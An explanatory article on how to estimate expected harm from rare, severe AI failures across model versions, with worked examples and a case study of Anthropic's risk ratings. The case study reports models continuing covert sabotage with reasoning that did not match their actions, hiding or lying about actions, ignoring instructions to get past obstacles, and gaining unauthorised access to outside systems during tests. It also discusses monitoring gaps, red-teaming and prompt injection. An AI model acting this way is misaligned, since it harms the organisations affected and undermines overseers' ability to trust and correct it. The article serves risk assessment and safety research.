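# Estimating expected harm from rare, severe failures across successive AI model versions

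## What is expected harm, and how is it calculated?

Expected harm is the average amount of damage an AI system does over a stated amount of use. It depends on how often each kind of failure happens and how bad it is. Insurers price policies on much the same quantity, which they call expected loss. A new model version usually fails less often in tests than its predecessor, but it may not be safer, because people then trust it with more, such as longer tasks, live databases and payments. A mistake that used to leave a wrong answer in a chat window can now wipe out a company's records.

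There is some public evidence of both movements. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study of how to insure AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) built one index of incidents involving the most capable models and another of how much people use them. From 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Meanwhile the worst single losses seem to have grown. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. By 2025 a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over fabricated claims in its AI search results, with tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts at stake. The incident index is rough because it rests on three annual figures and mixes real injuries with banned accounts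 and other harms that companies prevented. Trout and colleagues also point out that the falling ratio doesn't show the absolute level of risk or how the losses are distributed.

### The formula

The failure rate is the probability that one task or query ends in a failure of a stated kind. Severity is the size of the harm if that failure happens, in a stated unit such as dollars or deaths (choosing the unit is a problem in its own right). Exposure is the number and kind of tasks on which people use the version, including how much they allow it to do. Expected harm combines them:

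H = N × Σₖ (pₖ × sₖ)

Here N is the number of tasks, k runs over the kinds of failure, pₖ is the failure rate for kind k, and sₖ is its mean severity. If a version does very different types of work, such as answering customers and editing code, we calculate the sum for each type and add the results. Expected harm also depends on what the version is permitted to do. A model that can issue refunds can fail in ways that the same model without payment access cannot, so pₖ and sₖ describe a version in a particular set-up.

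Summing probability times severity is one natural way to calculate risk. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying how to combine them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes similar flexibility in general safety standards, which accept qualitative as well as numerical answers. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, consider several readings of the Act's definition and treat the sum of probability times severity as the most straightforward, but they object to relying on it alone. An extreme harm with a tiny probability can have a small product, so a regulator who looked only at the product would classify the system as minimal risk. This is a fair objection to using expected harm as the sole test of what to permit. It has less force when comparing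 two versions, where the likelier problem is that the catastrophic term is large and nobody has measured it.

Some care with units avoids a good deal of confusion. Gasiola and colleagues note that a system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether one asks about a single interaction or about a year of use by everybody. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the arithmetic for a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The average is one harmful output a day. (The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%, since some days bring none and others two or three.)

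Not every failure causes harm. A support agent may approve a refund it should have refused, but a separate check may stop the payment. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, therefore split the expected loss from one decision into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the mean severity of that harm. The formula above combines the last two in sₖ, the mean severity across all failures of a given kind, including harmless ones. If a check stops nine in ten bad refunds and each one that gets through costs $1,000, the mean severity of a bad refund is $100.

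From one version to the next, pₖ can fall while sₖ rises, because a company that sees its new model fail less often may drop the human approval step. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, calls for separate evidence on each factor: tests of the system to estimate the failure rate, deliberate challenges to the safeguards to estimate the chance that a failure gets through, and records of consequences to estimate the severity.

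A system can cause harm without failing, either by injuring people while working as its designers intended or by being misused. Srivastava gives these harms separate terms and calculates the misuse term from the chance that someone attempts misuse, the chance that the attempt succeeds, and the harm if it does. Total expected harm is the sum of all the terms, provided that no loss is counted twice. This holds even when failures are connected, for instance when one faulty update causes several kinds at once. Such connections affect how severe the worst years are, but not the average harm.

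Insurers treat both the number of events in a period and the loss from each event as random, then add up the losses. The average total is the average number of events times the mean loss, as before. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) apply this method to AI in *Dark Speculation*, but they worry most about harms that are left out of the calculation. They argue that people mostly know what can go wrong with a new drug and have to find out how often, whereas the most capable AI models may cause harms that nobody has yet imagined. Any kind of failure missing from the list adds zero to H, so the sum is a lower bound even if every listed term is correct.

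### Two versions compared

Suppose a developer replaces version A of a model with version B, and both versions have minor, serious and catastrophic failures. In this invented example, each minor failure costs $100, each serious one costs $100,000, and each catastrophic one costs $10 billion.

| Kind of failure | Severity | Rate per task, A | Expected harm per task, A | Rate per task, B | Expected harm per task, B |
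|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | $100 | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | $0.10 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | $0.01 |
| Serious | $100,000 | 10⁻⁶ (1 in 1 million) | $0.10 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ (1 in 5 million) | $0.02 |
| Catastrophic | $10 billion | 10⁻¹² (1 in 1 trillion) | $0.01 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ (1 in 20 billion) | $0.50 |
| All kinds | | about 1 in 1,000 | $0.21 | about 1 in 10,000 | $0.53 |

B's expected harm per task is two and a half times A's ($0.53 against $0.21), because its catastrophic failures are fifty times as frequent. Perhaps customers have given B control of systems that they never let A touch. Anyone who worked with both would still rightly call B more reliable, since it fails a tenth as often as A and has serious failures a fifth as often. Catastrophic failures make up 94% of B's expected harm and about 5% of A's. Over 10 billion tasks, the expected harm is $2.1 billion for A and $5.3 billion for B.

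The $5.3 billion is an average over many runs of 10 billion tasks, and no single run would cost that amount. B causes half a catastrophe per run on average, which means none in most runs, one in many of the rest, and occasionally more. A run costs about $300 million without a catastrophe and about $10.3 billion with one. A costs about $2 billion in a run without a catastrophe, so B would cost less than A in most runs. B's expected harm is higher only because of the runs in which it causes a catastrophe.

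Losses like B's are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total. In B's case, 94% of the expected harm comes from roughly one failure in two million. Earthquake damage is similar, since one bad earthquake can do more damage than decades of small ones. By contrast, the tallest person in a crowd of ten thousand adds almost nothing to the crowd's combined height.

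Trout and colleagues think that losses from AI agents could follow the same pattern. Agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, and three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of businesses at once. Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results more stable, but when a single loss can exceed all the others combined, each new policy may add more catastrophic risk than its premium covers.

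### Where the failure rates come from

The example uses invented rates. For a real model version, developers have to estimate the rates, and the methods they use measure different things.

In an ordinary evaluation, testers give the model a prepared set of tasks and count the failures. The resulting rate applies to real use only if the tasks resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers often choose test prompts because they are difficult, adversarial or high-stakes. Such prompts help find weaknesses but are a poor basis for estimating how often those weaknesses appear in real use. OpenAI, where they work, keeps a set called Challenging Prompts, made up of real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues checked whether scores on this set changed in the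 same direction as failure rates in real traffic from one GPT-5-series model to the next. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the directions matched 54% of the time, which is close to chance. When they instead had the new model answer a representative sample of recent real conversations, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time on the comparable behaviours.

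Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model fail. Its usual statistic is the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person or another model) counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate of the probability of success under an assumed range of attackers and a definition of undesirable behaviour. Changing the range of attackers or the definition changes the quantity being estimated, as does giving an attack many tries and keeping the best result instead of counting a single try. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is a property of the model, the testing procedure and the scoring rule together, so a stricter judge can raise it while the model stays the same.

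If an attack works 40% of the time, 0.4 is therefore the chance that it succeeds once somebody tries it, whereas pₖ also depends on how often people will try. Red-teaming does show that a kind of failure exists and should be included in the sum, which ordinary traffic may not show for years.

A language model can also answer the same question differently each time. Angell and colleagues use the term query risk for the probability that a model's answer to a particular query, sampled at random, is harmful. They sent five openly available models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the safeguards. When they took one answer per request, built from the most probable next word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer.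 The failure rate in deployment is the average query risk over all the queries that users actually send. The 74% figure is not that rate, because most of the query risks were small and few users send such requests. But a test with one answer per query can miss much of the risk that contributes to the average.

Observation in deployment covers the right mix of tasks by construction, but it comes after release and includes only the failures that somebody detects. Replaying old conversations through a new model, as Williams and colleagues did, is an attempt to get much of the same information before release. This method also becomes inadequate as failures get rarer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages and says that the company still needs red-teaming for rare and severe failures. *Training Agents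 to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) illustrates the difference in scale between testing and deployment with a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. Testers who tried a million prompts would most likely never see this failure, but users who sent ten billion would run into it about 100 times.

### Measured mean harm

If testers score the harm in each test and take the average, they get the measured mean harm. This may be close to expected harm per task when the failures are common and the tests are representative. Tests that are harder than real use tend to raise the measured mean. A kind of failure so rare that it never occurs in the tests adds nothing to the measured mean, however severe it is, so the measured mean omits its contribution to expected harm. Kaur compared eight evaluation suites with the size they would need and found them large enough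 for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Testing A and B on a million ordinary tasks each would almost certainly produce no catastrophe from either, and the averages would make B look safer.

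## Can a model that fails less often be expected to do more harm?

Yes. It happens whenever the damage that a model is in a position to do grows by a larger factor than its failure rate falls. For a single kind of failure, expected harm is N × p × s. If 1 stands for the old version and 2 for the new one, expected harm rises when

(N₂ × s₂) / (N₁ × s₁) > p₁ / p₂

A model that fails less often can be expected to do more harm if exposure times severity grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. If the two factors are equal, expected harm stays the same. Suppose the new version fails a tenth as often, but people use it three times as much and each failure does four times as much harm. Exposure times severity then grows by a factor of 3 × 4 = 12, while the failure rate falls by a factor of 10, so expected harm rises by 20%.

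The answer can differ between one task and a whole deployment. Expected harm per task doesn't depend on how much the model is used, so it rises only if severity grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. In the incident figures from Trout and colleagues, total incidents roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025 even though each use became safer. If severity had stayed the same, total expected harm would have roughly quadrupled too. A customer choosing between two versions cares mostly about harm per task, while a regulator or an insurer has more reason to care about the total. That total still needs to be compared with the harm from the people or older software that some of the extra use replaced, since they also made mistakes.

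Most models fail in many ways, so the comparison has to cover the total expected harm from all of them. In the earlier example of versions A and B, minor and serious failures made up $0.20 of A's expected harm of $0.21 per task, and B cut that $0.20 to $0.03. Expected harm from catastrophic failures would therefore have had to rise from $0.01 to $0.18 per task to cancel the improvement. That eighteenfold rise only means going from one catastrophe in a trillion tasks to one in about 56 billion, a difference no ordinary test would detect.

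Mean severity can rise while expected harm falls. If A's developer eliminated its minor failures and changed nothing else, the average cost of a failure would rise from about $210 to about $110,000, because only the expensive failures would be left, but expected harm would fall from $0.21 to $0.11 per task. B's expected harm is higher than A's because its average failure costs about $5,300, roughly 25 times as much as A's, while its failure rate is only ten times lower.

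### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest documented case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic gave to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says the model appeared to be the best-aligned the company had released, meaning that its behaviour came closest to what the company intends. The update still puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

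That rating covers only part of expected harm. It concerns a model whose own actions inside an organisation make a later disaster more likely, for instance by undermining safety research or weakening computer security. Anthropic left out honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. It also used an unusual measure of severity, the increase in the chance of something worse happening later. Its example of a very large increase is raising the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

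The test results were mostly good. According to *Overview*, an online guide to the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests of a new model), the rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. Attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads had previously succeeded about 20% of the time, but almost never worked on this model.

The rate of destructive actions in tests fell from 25% to 0.8%, a factor of about 31. If real use followed the tests, expected harm from these actions would have risen only if exposure times severity had grown by more than that factor over the same two generations. That could happen at a business that used to let the model edit test files and now lets it manage live customer records. Such growth is less plausible for the average user, though the average may matter less than the few users who entrust the most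 to the model. The tests measure only the change in the failure rate. Estimating the growth in exposure and severity would take data on what people let the model do and how much harm its mistakes cause them, and Anthropic judged that growth without putting a number on it.

Some failure rates went up. In one experiment in the system card, testers had the model take over work in which small acts to compromise a research project were already under way. Mythos Preview continued them in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and 12% for an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview. When Mythos Preview did continue, its actions failed to match its written reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. For this kind of failure, frequency did not fall to offset the growth in severity. This kind of failure is also closer than ordinary destructive actions to the harm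 the risk rating covers, so an average over all the alignment tests would make the risk look lower than the tests relevant to the rating do.

Anthropic gives three reasons to expect more risk from a better-behaved model, and each concerns a different part of the formula. Severity rises because a more capable model, especially one as good at breaking into computer systems as Mythos Preview, can do greater harm when it acts on a wrong aim or badly misunderstands a request. The model also tends to choose methods that an average user would not think of, so casual checking catches less and a larger share of its failures lead to harm. Exposure rises because people can get useful work out of the model with little supervision, so they give it more access and check on it less often.

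Exposure grows partly because the failure rate falls. Anthropic reported that its staff came to use the model widely because it had been reliable in early internal use, and that they often gave it more access and less human involvement than earlier models. An estimate of a new version's expected harm will therefore tend to be too low if it combines the new version's lower failure rate with its predecessor's pattern of use. The better the new version's test results are, the more its actual use is likely to differ from that pattern.

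Claw Times reported that Anthropic explains how a model that fails less often could do more harm by comparing it with an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a novice would. People hire the experienced guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to more remote places. The comparison is helpful, but it shows only that this is possible. A guide who makes a tenth as many mistakes as a novice, on climbs where each mistake is five times as likely to kill someone, is still safer.

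To reach its rating, Anthropic asked whether the model would attempt something seriously harmful and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. It was moderately confident that the model would not attempt it, but less confident than it had been about earlier models. This was partly because Mythos Preview is known to occasionally ignore instructions or common sense to get past a technical obstacle, even if the side effects could be damaging. Anthropic saw no hidden aim behind this, but thought that an extreme case could do serious harm, for example by leaving a permanent security hole. Its automated monitoring found dishonesty about such actions, or attempts to make them harder to notice, in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's outputs (0.0002%). Over 50 million outputs, that could still mean almost a hundred cases.

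While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also found errors in its own training, monitoring, testing and security. It did not think they posed a significant risk with this model, but wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable ones. Anthropic would probably also rate the risk higher for a much more capable model with the same tendencies as Mythos Preview, so keeping safeguards as they are is not enough to keep risk low. To meet the break-even condition, the failure rate has to keep falling at least as fast as exposure times severity grows.

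### Anthropic's ratings from 2025 to 2026

Mythos Preview's rating is one of a series that began in October 2025 with the assessment of Claude Opus 4 in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Later ratings appeared in risk reports and in system cards, including those for Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). From version 5 on, each Mythos model has a counterpart called Fable. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse so that Anthropic can offer it to everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

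| Date | Version | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
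| July 2026 | Opus 5 | No new concerning alignment properties; no more capable overall than Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |
| November 2026 | Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | Low |

In this series "low" is worse than "very low", and the rating has risen twice at the top of the model range, in April and in August, for different reasons. Anthropic attributed the April rise mainly to capability, because Mythos Preview could do more than Opus 4.6 and people relied on it more. Sonnet 5 fits the same pattern on a smaller scale, since it is the most capable model in its family and has the highest rating.

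On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards that the released versions have. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported another incident. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which it was supposed to have internet access.

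Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company had raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. In the system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic attributed the change to its "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures. The company had thought in April that it had a riskier model, but it made the August change because it had become less sure how risky its existing models were.

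Greater uncertainty can be a good reason to raise an estimate of expected harm, because the estimate averages over every possibility the assessor considers. Suppose an assessor believes that a model causes a serious incident once in a million runs. The assessor then learns of an unexpected incident and now sees a 10% chance that the true rate is one in 10,000. The weighted average of the two rates is about one in 92,000, so the estimate has risen elevenfold even though the model has not changed.

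The search for further incidents gives another reason to distrust the earlier ratings. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts in which it believed the model might have had internet access. The scan missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so it had already happened when Anthropic rated that model's risk in February. A scan of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. The blogger Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company bases its reassurance partly on noticing misbehaviour, yet it noticed these incidents only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This seems a strong objection to confidence in monitoring, though the incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary use, where models have their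 safeguards and nobody has told them that their targets are simulated.

The two explanations overlap more than the company's summaries suggest. Part of the April rise also came from uncertainty, because Anthropic thought Mythos Preview's greater skill at acting covertly made the company's own assessment less trustworthy. The August report covered Model 2, which Mowshowitz describes as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, so capability had also grown.

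The scope of the ratings has also changed. In the Opus 4.6 report Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but two months later it excluded honest mistakes. For Mythos Preview it considered only use inside the company, because few outsiders had access, whereas the reports before and after also considered harm through other AI developers and governments. Mythos Preview therefore got a higher rating than Opus 4.6 on a narrower definition of the risk, which makes the April rise more striking. Because the definition changed between reports, plotting the ratings as a single line would be misleading.

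All of these are verbal ratings by the company that makes and sells the models, not measurements. A reader can't tell whether "low" means twice as much risk as "very low" or a hundred times as much. The ratings are also too coarse to show small changes. For example, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behaviour, but it rated the risk from both as "very low".

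Mowshowitz found an arithmetic problem in Anthropic's August report, which treats risk as a sum of expected harms. Anthropic's argument supported a rating of "very low", and the company chose "low" out of caution. But one part of that sum, the risk that somebody deliberately engineers a model to misbehave, was already rated "low". A sum of harms can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the total had to be at least "low". If he is right, caution explains less of the August change than it seemed to.

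Outsiders have checked some of this work, with varying access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and an internal Anthropic team each reviewed the October 2025 report. Both saw evidence beyond the report and agreed with its assessment of the level of risk, but doubted some of its arguments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August 2026 report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

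The latest rating, for the 5.2 models, stayed at "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He is less happy with how the company arrives at its ratings: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Still, he thinks the resulting decisions are good most of the time.

### When failures become less severe

Severity can also fall from one version to the next. The best evidence comes from an August 2025 OpenAI study, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues. Developers had usually trained chat models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it in full or refuse. This works well when the user's bad intent is obvious, but when intent is unclear, a model that wrongly accepts a harmful request answers it in full, so its failures tend to be severe.

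Yuan and colleagues instead trained models on the safety of the answer, a method they call safe-completion training. It penalizes answers that break the safety rules, with larger penalties for worse violations, and rewards safe answers more when they are more helpful. When a question could come from a student or a criminal, the model can learn to explain the general idea and leave out the details that would make the answer dangerous.

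The researchers compared GPT-5, which OpenAI trained in this way, with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. Because the two models differ in many other ways, the researchers also ran controlled experiments to isolate the effect of the safety training. In both comparisons, the models trained with the new method were safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and their remaining failures were less severe. They were also more helpful, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more often.

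This is good evidence that p and s can fall together, and it counts against any general rule that more capable models fail more severely. It doesn't contradict the Mythos Preview case, which concerns a different term. Yuan and colleagues compared only the content of the models' answers, so their results leave out any growth in how much people use the new version or what they let it do. They also judged severity from the text of an answer. This method is reasonable for a chatbot, whose harm mostly comes from what it tells people, but it would miss much of the harm from an agent that acts on real systems.

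Developers can make failures less severe when they can judge how bad an output is during training and penalise the worst outputs most. This is much harder for agents, because the harm from the same action depends on where it happens. Deleting a folder does no harm if there is a backup but may ruin a small business if there isn't, and the model may have no way to tell whether a backup exists. Better training can still make such actions rarer. Anthropic reported a substantial reduction in reckless and destructive actions from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, but that result covers only how often they happen, and the harm from each one could have risen or fallen.

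An agent's failures are likely to become more severe when each new version gets broader access, longer tasks and fewer human checks. Severity is likely to stay level or fall when the people deploying the model keep its permissions fixed, cap what it can spend and make its actions reversible. A shop that upgrades its support agent but keeps a $100 limit on refunds should get most of the benefit of the lower failure rate, provided the new version can't get around the limit. Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview's skill in software and cybersecurity made it better at getting around restrictions.

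Reviewing a model's actions afterwards helps only if someone can still undo the damage. Much of Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview worked this way, and the company acknowledged that such monitoring is unsuitable for irreversible actions. In deployments that rely on it, ordinary mistakes should do less harm as detection improves, while irreversible ones do as much harm as before, or more if the model has greater access.

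## How can the severity of a failure be given a number?

Most safety tests do no damage. A model that explains how to make a poison is answering a tester, and an agent that deletes a company's records is deleting copies on an isolated system. Testers therefore have to impute the severity sₖ by having a judge, either a person or another model, rate the harm that the failure could have caused. Records of real losses would be better evidence, but hardly any exist for the worst failures of a new version.

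### Three scoring schemes

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, put 2,400 hazardous questions from 12 scientific fields to language models and scored each response as

S = L × R × (E + N) / 8

L is the hazard level of the question, from 1 to 5. R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. E measures how close the answer comes to a plan someone could carry out, and N measures how much it adds to what is already easy to find, both from 1 to 4. A refusal scores 0, and an answer scores between 0.25 and 5.

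The hazard level depends on how strictly the law controls the substance or technique and on what the questioner seems to want. A purely defensive question is level 1 whatever its subject, while an open request to turn a tightly controlled substance into a weapon is level 5. Three language models vote on the level. When experts applied the same rules to 360 of the questions, their level matched the models' 91% of the time and was never more than one level away. So the levels are reproducible, but the rules don't establish that a level 5 harm is five times as large as a level 1 harm.

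Separating refusals from the quality of the answers is useful. OpenAI's o3 refused 82% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 19%, so o3 had the lower average score over all questions (0.60 against 1.44). Among the questions each model answered, o3's average was nearly twice as high (3.37 against 1.78). It failed less often and its failures were worse. (The published averages are slightly higher than the formula allows for the published E and N ratings, so they are safer to use for ranking models than as amounts.)

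Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, calculate a quantity that they call expected harm:

expected harm = (1 − refusal rate) × mean severity of the answers given

The severity of an answer is the sum of four ratings, each from 0 to 25, for completeness, ease of carrying it out, availability of the materials and novelty. The researchers asked twelve commercial models 200 questions about chemistry and biology. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered all of them with a mean severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not answer 10.5% of the questions, but its answers had a mean severity of 77.1, so its expected harm was almost the same, at 69.0.

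Jin and colleagues warn that these figures are rubric points per question, not a calibrated estimate of real-world harm. Severity is also narrower here than in the formula for H. The four ratings measure how usable the instructions are, so two equally usable sets of instructions get the same score even if one could injure a single person and the other thousands.

By this measure, severity did not fall over 41 months of releases. In each of the three families with several models, the newest scored higher than the oldest, by about 3 points for GPT and DeepSeek and 9 for Claude, although the Claude comparison is between a small early model and a large recent one. OpenAI's safe-completion study did find milder failures on a four-level scale, but it used different questions and a different definition of severity.

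The refusal rate in *FUSE* includes empty replies, which probably come from a filter outside the model. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 1% of the questions in words, and another 17% got empty replies. Its expected harm was 63.9, the third lowest of the twelve models. If the empty replies had been answers of its usual severity, its expected harm would have been 77.2, the highest. A customer who uses the same model without the filter could face a quite different risk.

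The third scheme concerns medical advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, three physicians to each action. They judged how much harm a patient could suffer if a doctor took a wrong action or left out a right one. A mild harm has a weight of 1, a moderate harm 8 and a severe harm 24. These weights enter a score called F1:

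F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the weighted share of the model's recommendations that are appropriate, and recall is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that the model recommends. Suppose a patient needs four actions, and omitting them would cause severe, moderate, mild and mild harm, with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1. A model that omits only the last action has a recall of 33/34, or 97%, while one that omits only the first has a recall of 10/34, or 29%. Without weights, both would have a recall of 75%.

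Wu and colleagues arrived at the number 24 by trying many combinations of weights and choosing the lowest ones at which small changes to the weights hardly altered the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to make a ranking dependable, but it doesn't use data on injuries, so it gives no reason to think that a severe error does 24 times as much harm as a mild one.

### What a bounded scale does

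On a scale from 1 to 5, a catastrophe counts at most five times as much as a trivial failure. Real losses vary far more. The database of nuclear accidents compiled for *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) includes any event that caused a death or at least $50,000 in property damage. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives an expected cost of $170 billion for the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which is 3.4 million times that $50,000 threshold.

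The earlier example of versions A and B shows how much this matters. Suppose a tester gives a minor failure 1 point, a serious one 3 and a catastrophic one 5, with the same failure rates as before.

| Kind of failure | Points each | A, points per billion tasks | B, points per billion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Serious | 3 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 0.005 | 0.25 |
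| Total points | | about 1,003,000 | about 100,600 |
| Expected harm in dollars | | $210 million | $530 million |

Measured in points, A does ten times as much harm as B, but measured in dollars, B does more. Catastrophes dominate B's expected harm in dollars but make up only about one part in 400,000 of its points. The point scale causes this by giving catastrophes too little weight, and more testing would not fix it because the table already uses the exact failure rates.

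A steeper scale may not change which model scores worse. With the medical weights of 1, 8 and 24, A still scores about ten times as high as B. If minor and serious failures stay at 1 and 3 points, a catastrophe must be worth more than 18 million points for B to score worse than A.

Some scales compress the top end even more. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that read both images and text, GPT-4o rates the possible consequences of each request from 0 to 10. Lethal and catastrophic harms share the range from 7 to 10, so a request that could kill one person scores at least 70% as much as one that could kill a million. The benchmark uses these ratings to calculate an average harm severity.

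The nuclear industry has used a capped scale for decades. The International Nuclear Event Scale runs from 1 to 7, and each level is supposed to mean roughly ten times as much radiation released as the one below. Wheatley and colleagues fitted a line relating these levels to financial damage, which puts the cost of a level 7 accident at about $4.5 billion. Fukushima cost nearly 40 times as much and would have needed a level of 10.6. The cap therefore understates the severity of an accident that accounts for almost 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents in their database.

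### Averaging ranks as if they were amounts

Even without an upper limit, many severity scales would show only the order of their levels. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, compares them to school grades. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so adding or averaging the levels has no defined meaning. Replacing "high risk" and "moderate impact" with 3 and 2 makes it look reasonable to multiply them, although few people would try to multiply the words.

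Averaging severity ratings can mislead even when every level has a clear meaning. On a scale where each point stands for a tenfold increase in cost, a $1,000 loss is 3 points and a $10 billion loss is 10. Suppose one model has ten failures that cost $100,000 each, for an average of 5 points. Another has nine failures that cost $1,000 each and one that costs $10 billion, for an average of 3.7. The second model looks better, although its mean loss is about $1 billion, ten thousand times the first model's. Converting each rating back to a dollar amount before averaging avoids this problem.

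Coarse scales can also hide frequent small harms. Krisper retells an example that uses a US military standard to compare two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. The frequency scale is capped, so both leaks get its top rating, and the second ranks higher because each spill is larger. This error runs in the opposite direction from the one in the example of A and B.

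### Errors by the judge

Any scheme also depends on judges who can recognise a severe failure, and experts often disagree. Li and colleagues had three doctoral researchers rate answers to 173 hazardous questions, which took about an hour and a half per answer. For a single overall rating of harmfulness, their agreement was 0.57, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was higher on how executable the answer was (0.81), how much it added to public knowledge (0.77), and the combined score (0.83). Breaking the judgement into parts helped, though some of the agreement on the combined score may come from the hazard level, which was the same for every rater.

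Language models are cheaper judges, but they make some odd errors. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 automatic measures on whether they ranked truly harmful answers above harmless ones. Several judges gave very high scores to answers that promised a guide and then stopped. One averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these answers, even though it was instructed to treat them as safe. Another averaged only 0.08 on harmful content presented as an educational example of what not to do.

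The best of these existing measures, which scored 0.823 out of 1, counted how many words of a known harmful answer reappeared in the new one. It therefore requires a known harmful answer, which testers won't have for a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Yang and colleagues then trained their own judge, which did better than all the existing measures.

Judges can also fail to detect whether dangerous instructions would work. Li and colleagues altered key quantities in harmful answers so that the procedures would fail. The score from their own method, which checks answers against retrieved evidence, fell by 27%, while scores from judges that gave one overall rating hardly changed. Adding safety warnings to harmful answers cut another method's score by 54%, even though the answers remained just as harmful.

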